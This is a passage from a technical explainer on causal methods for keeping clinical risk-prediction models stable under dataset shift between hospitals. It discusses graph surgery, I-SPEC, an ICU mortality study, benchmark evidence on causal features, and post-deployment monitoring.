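All three did better than the ordinary model once the ordering policy was far enough from the one in training. The counterfactual model had the smallest worst-case error, but only slightly smaller than surgery's. Its error was nearly constant across policies, whereas surgery's was noticeably lower under some, so surgery may be better on average. The counterfactual model did worse than surgery on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. It had been trained to minimise squared error, and the least favourable environment depends on the error measure.

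Surgery can even do worse than a model that uses less information. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) proved that using all the stable information is not always best in the worst case. In an invented example, 20% of patients have a disease, and a test detects every case but is positive for 25% of healthy people. Hospitals differ in whom they test. Surgery predicts a risk of 50% after a positive result, 0% after a negative one and 20% without a test.

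If a hospital tests only healthy patients, every sick patient gets a prediction of 20% and a quarter of the healthy ones get 50%, so the mean squared error is 0.178. Predicting 20% for everyone would give 0.160. The worst case covers every possible testing policy, including ones like this that no real hospital would use.

Liu and colleagues also found that using everything is optimal when T has no direct effect on any variable downstream of a mutable effect of T. The example does not meet this condition, because the disease affects both who gets the test and the result.

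A developer therefore can't always rely on the algorithm's last step, which picks the candidate with the lowest error on data from the training environments. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) make the same point about models whose users react to them, such as drivers who choose a different car colour to get cheaper insurance. The predictor chosen this way may not be the best in the worst case.

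Liu and colleagues replaced this step with an estimate of each subset's worst-case error, which they made by training a neural network to find the most damaging way for the mutable variables to respond to their causes. They tested this on patients in an Alzheimer's study, using brain scans, demographics and genetic data to predict scores on a questionnaire about daily activities. They learned the graph from the data and used seven age groups as the environments, four for training and three for testing.

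In the worst age group, their method had a mean squared error of 0.89, compared with 1.07 for surgery, which came second of the ten methods, and 1.40 for the ordinary model. Subsets with lower error on the validation data tended to have higher error in the worst age group, so the usual selection rule was misleading. Trying all 33 million subsets would have taken about 6.4 years, but grouping subsets that must have the same worst-case error cut this to 42 hours. The age groups were small (27 patients in the youngest and 42 in the oldest), so the exact errors are uncertain.

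## I-SPEC: learning the graph from data and choosing which changes to guard against

Counterfactual normalization and graph surgery both rely on a causal graph that the developer draws from existing knowledge. Subbaswamy and colleagues called this the main limitation of their 2022 framework. If the developer forgets an arrow or draws one backwards, a path that looks closed may be open, in which case the predictor isn't stable. It is harder to draw the whole graph with confidence when there are many variables, as there are in hospital records.

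In the aspirin example, leaving one arrow out of the graph makes graph surgery's predictions depend on which hospital supplied the training data. Suppose smoking also causes chest pain through heart disease, but the graph omits this effect. Among aspirin takers without lung cancer, say 15% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have chest pain, with the other numbers as before. The share of smokers among these patients depends on the hospital's prescribing policy, so P(C | T, A), which graph surgery treats as fixed physiology, differs between hospitals. For a patient on aspirin who has chest pain, graph surgery gives a cancer risk of 50% when trained at the first hospital and 65% when trained at the second. Without the effect through heart disease, it gave 56% at both.

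With I-SPEC, which Subbaswamy and Saria introduced in 2020, the developer learns the graph from data and then decides which changes to guard against.

### Learning the graph

The developer pools data from several hospitals, adds a variable that records which hospital each patient came from, and specifies that no other variable causes this one. The FCI (fast causal inference) algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed in the 1990s, then searches for a graph that fits the data. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line if a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either among all patients or among patients who are alike in some other respect. It then works out as many arrow directions as it can from the pattern of independences.

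The result is a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which represents all the causal graphs that imply the same independences. Each end of a line has one of three marks. A tail at X means X causes the other variable, perhaps indirectly, and an arrowhead at X means it doesn't. A circle means the data are consistent with either. If a line has arrowheads at both ends, neither variable causes the other, so an unobserved common cause must link them.

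Subbaswamy and Saria illustrate this with a graph that has the same structure as the aspirin example, plus one recorded cause of T. Call this cause asbestos exposure, R. FCI can then detect the effect of smoking without any data on smoking:

- Hospitals that prescribe more aspirin have the same rate of lung cancer as the others, so aspirin doesn't affect cancer.
- People exposed to asbestos get more lung cancer but don't take more aspirin, so cancer doesn't affect aspirin use.
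- Within a hospital, aspirin use and cancer are nevertheless related, so they must have an unobserved common cause.

FCI also finds the arrows from hospital to aspirin, from aspirin to chest pain, and from cancer to chest pain. It can't determine whether asbestos causes cancer or only shares a cause with it, but this doesn't affect the prediction.

It could also find the forgotten arrow. If smoking caused chest pain, the rate of chest pain would differ between hospitals even among patients with the same aspirin use and diagnosis. FCI would then keep a line between hospital and chest pain, showing the developer that P(C | T, A) isn't fixed.

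### Choosing the changes and searching for a predictor

A variable is a candidate for the list of mutable variables if the PAG shows that the hospital may directly affect it. In the example, aspirin is the only candidate. The developer can leave candidates off the list and add variables whose mechanisms were the same at all the training hospitals but might change elsewhere.

I-SPEC then searches through subsets of the features and keeps the best candidate, as graph surgery does. For each subset it first checks whether the distribution of T with the mutable variables set by do is the same as an ordinary prediction from some stable set of features. If not, it runs the CIDP algorithm, a version of the ID algorithm for PAGs that Amin Jaber and colleagues published in 2019. CIDP looks for a formula that is correct in every graph the PAG stands for. In the example, the search gives

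P(T | R, C, do(A)) ∝ P(T | R) · P(C | T, A)

whereas pruning could use only asbestos exposure.

Subbaswamy and Saria proved that if I-SPEC's assumptions hold, any predictor it returns is stable to the listed changes. They also proved that I-SPEC finds every stable feature set that methods like causal transfer learning could find from the same data. But it may miss some other stable predictors, since nobody had proved that CIDP always finds a formula when one exists.

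Requiring a predictor to be stable in every possible graph is cautious, but it may rule out predictors that are stable in the true graph. In 2022 Subbaswamy and colleagues described the alternative of finding a stable predictor for each possible graph separately. Some of these candidates may be unstable, so the developer needs data from a new hospital to choose among them.

### One hospital, and what I-SPEC still assumes

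I-SPEC can also run on data from one hospital, but the developer then has to choose the mutable variables entirely from prior knowledge, as with graph surgery. The graph is also less informative. In the aspirin example, FCI compared hospitals to rule out an effect of aspirin on lung cancer. With only one hospital, it wouldn't be able to do that, and I-SPEC would find no stable predictor. I-SPEC would find one again if the developer added the fact that aspirin doesn't affect lung cancer.

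Learning the graph also replaces the developer's assumptions with statistical ones. The main one is faithfulness, the assumption that two variables are independent in the data only if the graph implies it. This can fail if influences cancel out. In the previous section's numerical example, one hospital gave aspirin mostly to smokers and the other mostly to non-smokers. If both contributed the same number of patients, aspirin and cancer would look unrelated in the pooled data. FCI would remove the line between them, and I-SPEC could then classify the ordinary model as stable. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a weak association in a small dataset is hard to distinguish from none, so the tests can produce the same error.

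The search is also as slow as graph surgery's. Subbaswamy and Saria suggest faster searches that don't try every subset, but these may miss the best predictor. I-SPEC also requires the hospitals to record the same variables.

### The mortality study

Subbaswamy and Saria tested I-SPEC on 24,787 intensive-care patients from three hospitals in their institution's network. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict death in hospital. The data had 17 real features: 12 physiological measurements, age, type of admission and three chronic diseases.

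The eighteenth feature, whether the laboratory tests took place in the morning or at night, was simulated. At hospital 1, 65% of the patients who died had morning tests, compared with 40% of survivors. At hospital 3 the percentages were reversed, and at hospital 2 both were 50%.

In the learned graph, the hospital possibly affected 12 variables. Guarding against changes in all of them would leave little to predict from, so Subbaswamy and Saria guarded against changes in only admission type and lab time. They reasoned that administrative habits shouldn't affect a patient's predicted risk, but that physiological changes should. For example, if hospitals treat patients differently, the mechanism that determines blood bicarbonate changes, and they considered this change clinically meaningful.

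That reasoning is not entirely convincing. A model trained at hospital 1 relies on the relationship between bicarbonate and death there. If different treatment at hospital 3 changes that relationship, the model doesn't adapt, and its predictions can be wrong. The better argument for a short list is that a long one lowers accuracy. The table gives the median AUROC over 100 random splits of the data, with every model trained at hospital 1.

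| Model | Features used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| guards against every detected shift | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| guards against admission type and lab time | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Guarding against everything performed worse than guarding against nothing, even at hospital 3, where the link between lab time and death had reversed. Guarding against the shorter list of changes lowered performance by 0.05 at hospital 1 and raised it by 0.01 and 0.02 at the other two. These gains are small, given that Subbaswamy and Saria built the reversal into the data.

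They also trained each kind of model at two different hospitals and compared how the two versions ranked the same patients. The median rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, was 0.82 for the ordinary model, 0.86 for the shorter list and 0.90 for the longer one. The ordinary model's correlation sometimes fell as low as 0.34, so a patient's rank could depend heavily on where the model was trained.

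The winning model was probably pruned. Subbaswamy and Saria describe it as a logistic regression on 13 of the 18 features, without admission type or lab time. They give no interventional formula for it, although they do for their simulated data. If the model was pruned, the study supports guarding against only selected shifts but doesn't test whether interventional predictors are better than pruned ones on real patients. It also doesn't compare the model with the obvious alternative of dropping only lab time.

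Hospitals 2 and 3 weren't entirely new to the method either, because Subbaswamy and Saria learned the graph from all three hospitals' data. The graph also contains at least one error, and it involves lab time, the only variable whose causes were known for certain. They generated lab time from whether the patient died, so in these data the arrow should run from death to lab time. The learned graph instead has arrowheads at both ends, which would mean that the two share an unobserved cause. The error did no harm because neither stable model used lab time.

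### Does protection pay when the shifts are natural?

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest independent test of causal features. It covers 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each naturally divided into environments, such as regions of the United States. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research to identify the features that almost certainly cause T, and a wider set that arguably do. For diabetes, the first set included education and former smoking, and the second added obesity, which diabetes treatment can also affect.

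In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature were the most accurate in both the training and the new environments, within the margin of error. Restricting models to causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between the two. In seven tasks, models trained on only the stricter causal set mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Invariant risk minimization and four related methods could run on eight of the tasks, where they did no better than ordinary models trained on the wider causal set.

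This is strong evidence against using only the causes of T, but Saria's methods don't do that. They also use an effect of T, such as chest pain, if its mechanism is stable, and Nastl and Hardt's results fit this. Five of their tasks had clear effects of T among the features, and adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment in all five. Nastl and Hardt didn't test graph surgery, counterfactual normalization or I-SPEC.

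Two of their other results are more worrying for Saria's approach. They drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and apart from a few in one education task, none did significantly better in the new environment than the full set. These subsets weren't chosen for stability, but if a few unstable features had been making predictions much worse, some of the subsets without them should have done better. They also found that FCI identified causes of T in only one of 14 tasks. I-SPEC needs the whole graph and not just the causes of T (in the mortality study, age was the only one), so it may still work when FCI finds none. But the result suggests that developers may not learn much from running FCI on ordinary datasets.

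Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tasks were a poor test of the theory. They looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the models. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were among those whose relationship to T changed most between environments. In the income task, these included race and place of birth. Many of the other features had a relationship to T that hardly changed, so including them unsurprisingly helped. In a simulation where the non-causal features reversed their relationship to T, the model with only the causal feature did better.

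The reply explains the result but doesn't justify the rule. Nastl and Hardt had already said that the theory's assumptions probably don't hold in such data, and a developer can't look at the new environment beforehand to see which features changed. The reply does support asking which mechanisms will change, as Saria's group does, rather than which features are causes.

The size of the change also matters. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argued in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset can test causal methods only if a misleading correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the new environment. The simulated lab times meet this condition by design.

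I-SPEC's own simulation gives an idea of how large a shift must be for protection to be worth having. Subbaswamy and Saria used linear mechanisms and varied the unobserved confounder's effect on the mutable variable. This effect was 4 at one training site and 8 at the other, and ranged from −5 to 17 in the tests. Their equations imply a mean squared error of 0.13 for the interventional predictor and 0.26 for the pruned one at every site. The ordinary model's error is below 0.13 when the effect is between about 1.5 and 12, but rises to 0.57 when the effect is −5. In this example, protection is therefore worth having only if the effect at the new site is at least about 2.5 below the lower training value or about 4 above the higher one.

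Tests of *CausalShift* (2026), a framework that draws on the 2022 theory, show a similar pattern. The framework chooses causal methods based on what the developer knows and what data are available, and uses purely statistical methods if no causal method is feasible. On a benchmark built around a misleading correlation, it cut the gap between accuracy in the training and new environments by 72.5 percentage points, but it only matched ordinary training on five prediction tasks with mild shifts between American states.

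*CAFE* (2026) achieved better results on natural shifts. It uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new features, without strictly excluding any. Its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival method that constructs features from correlations did worse than using the original features alone. This suggests that a rough graph can be useful even when it isn't reliable enough for a guarantee.

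*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports that a model trained on younger patients was highly accurate on those aged 76 and over. The model uses only direct causes of the outcome, so it is closer to what Nastl and Hardt tested than to I-SPEC. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggested that causal methods might help to predict pneumonia deaths outside the hospital, where the misleading association between asthma and survival would matter, and to predict hospital deaths after a change of record system.

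A few labelled cases from the new site may help more than a stricter guarantee. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied a developer who has plenty of training data, a small labelled sample from the new site, and a list of feature sets that might be stable. This is the situation of someone who has learned only part of the graph. They proved, for linear regression, that the developer can exploit the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by at least roughly

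log(number of candidates) / number of labelled cases

provided the training data are ample and the features themselves don't shift too much. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can do so reliably. Large changes in mechanisms produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. But the developer has to wait for those labelled cases, which is what Saria's group wanted to avoid.

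### Monitoring models in use

A hospital has to monitor a model after installing it if it can't be sure the model's developer anticipated every change. Few hospitals seem to do this well. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI systems used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring. Methods that anticipate shifts are probably even rarer in practice. An undated newsletter for physicians, AI in Medicine's *Dataset Shift in Clinical AI*, describes them as mainly academic and recommends surveillance in the meantime.

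In 2022 Saria and her co-authors still argued for anticipating shifts, but they also suggested a way to check a finished model before it goes into use. The developer first learns from several datasets which mechanisms have changed, then reweights the test patients to imitate one of these changes. If the predicted risks no longer match the actual rates, the model isn't stable to that change. This check needs no patients from the new hospital, but it can only test for changes that the developer has already thought of or seen. For other changes, the graph is still useful as a list of what to monitor, since any mechanism the developer assumed to be fixed could change.
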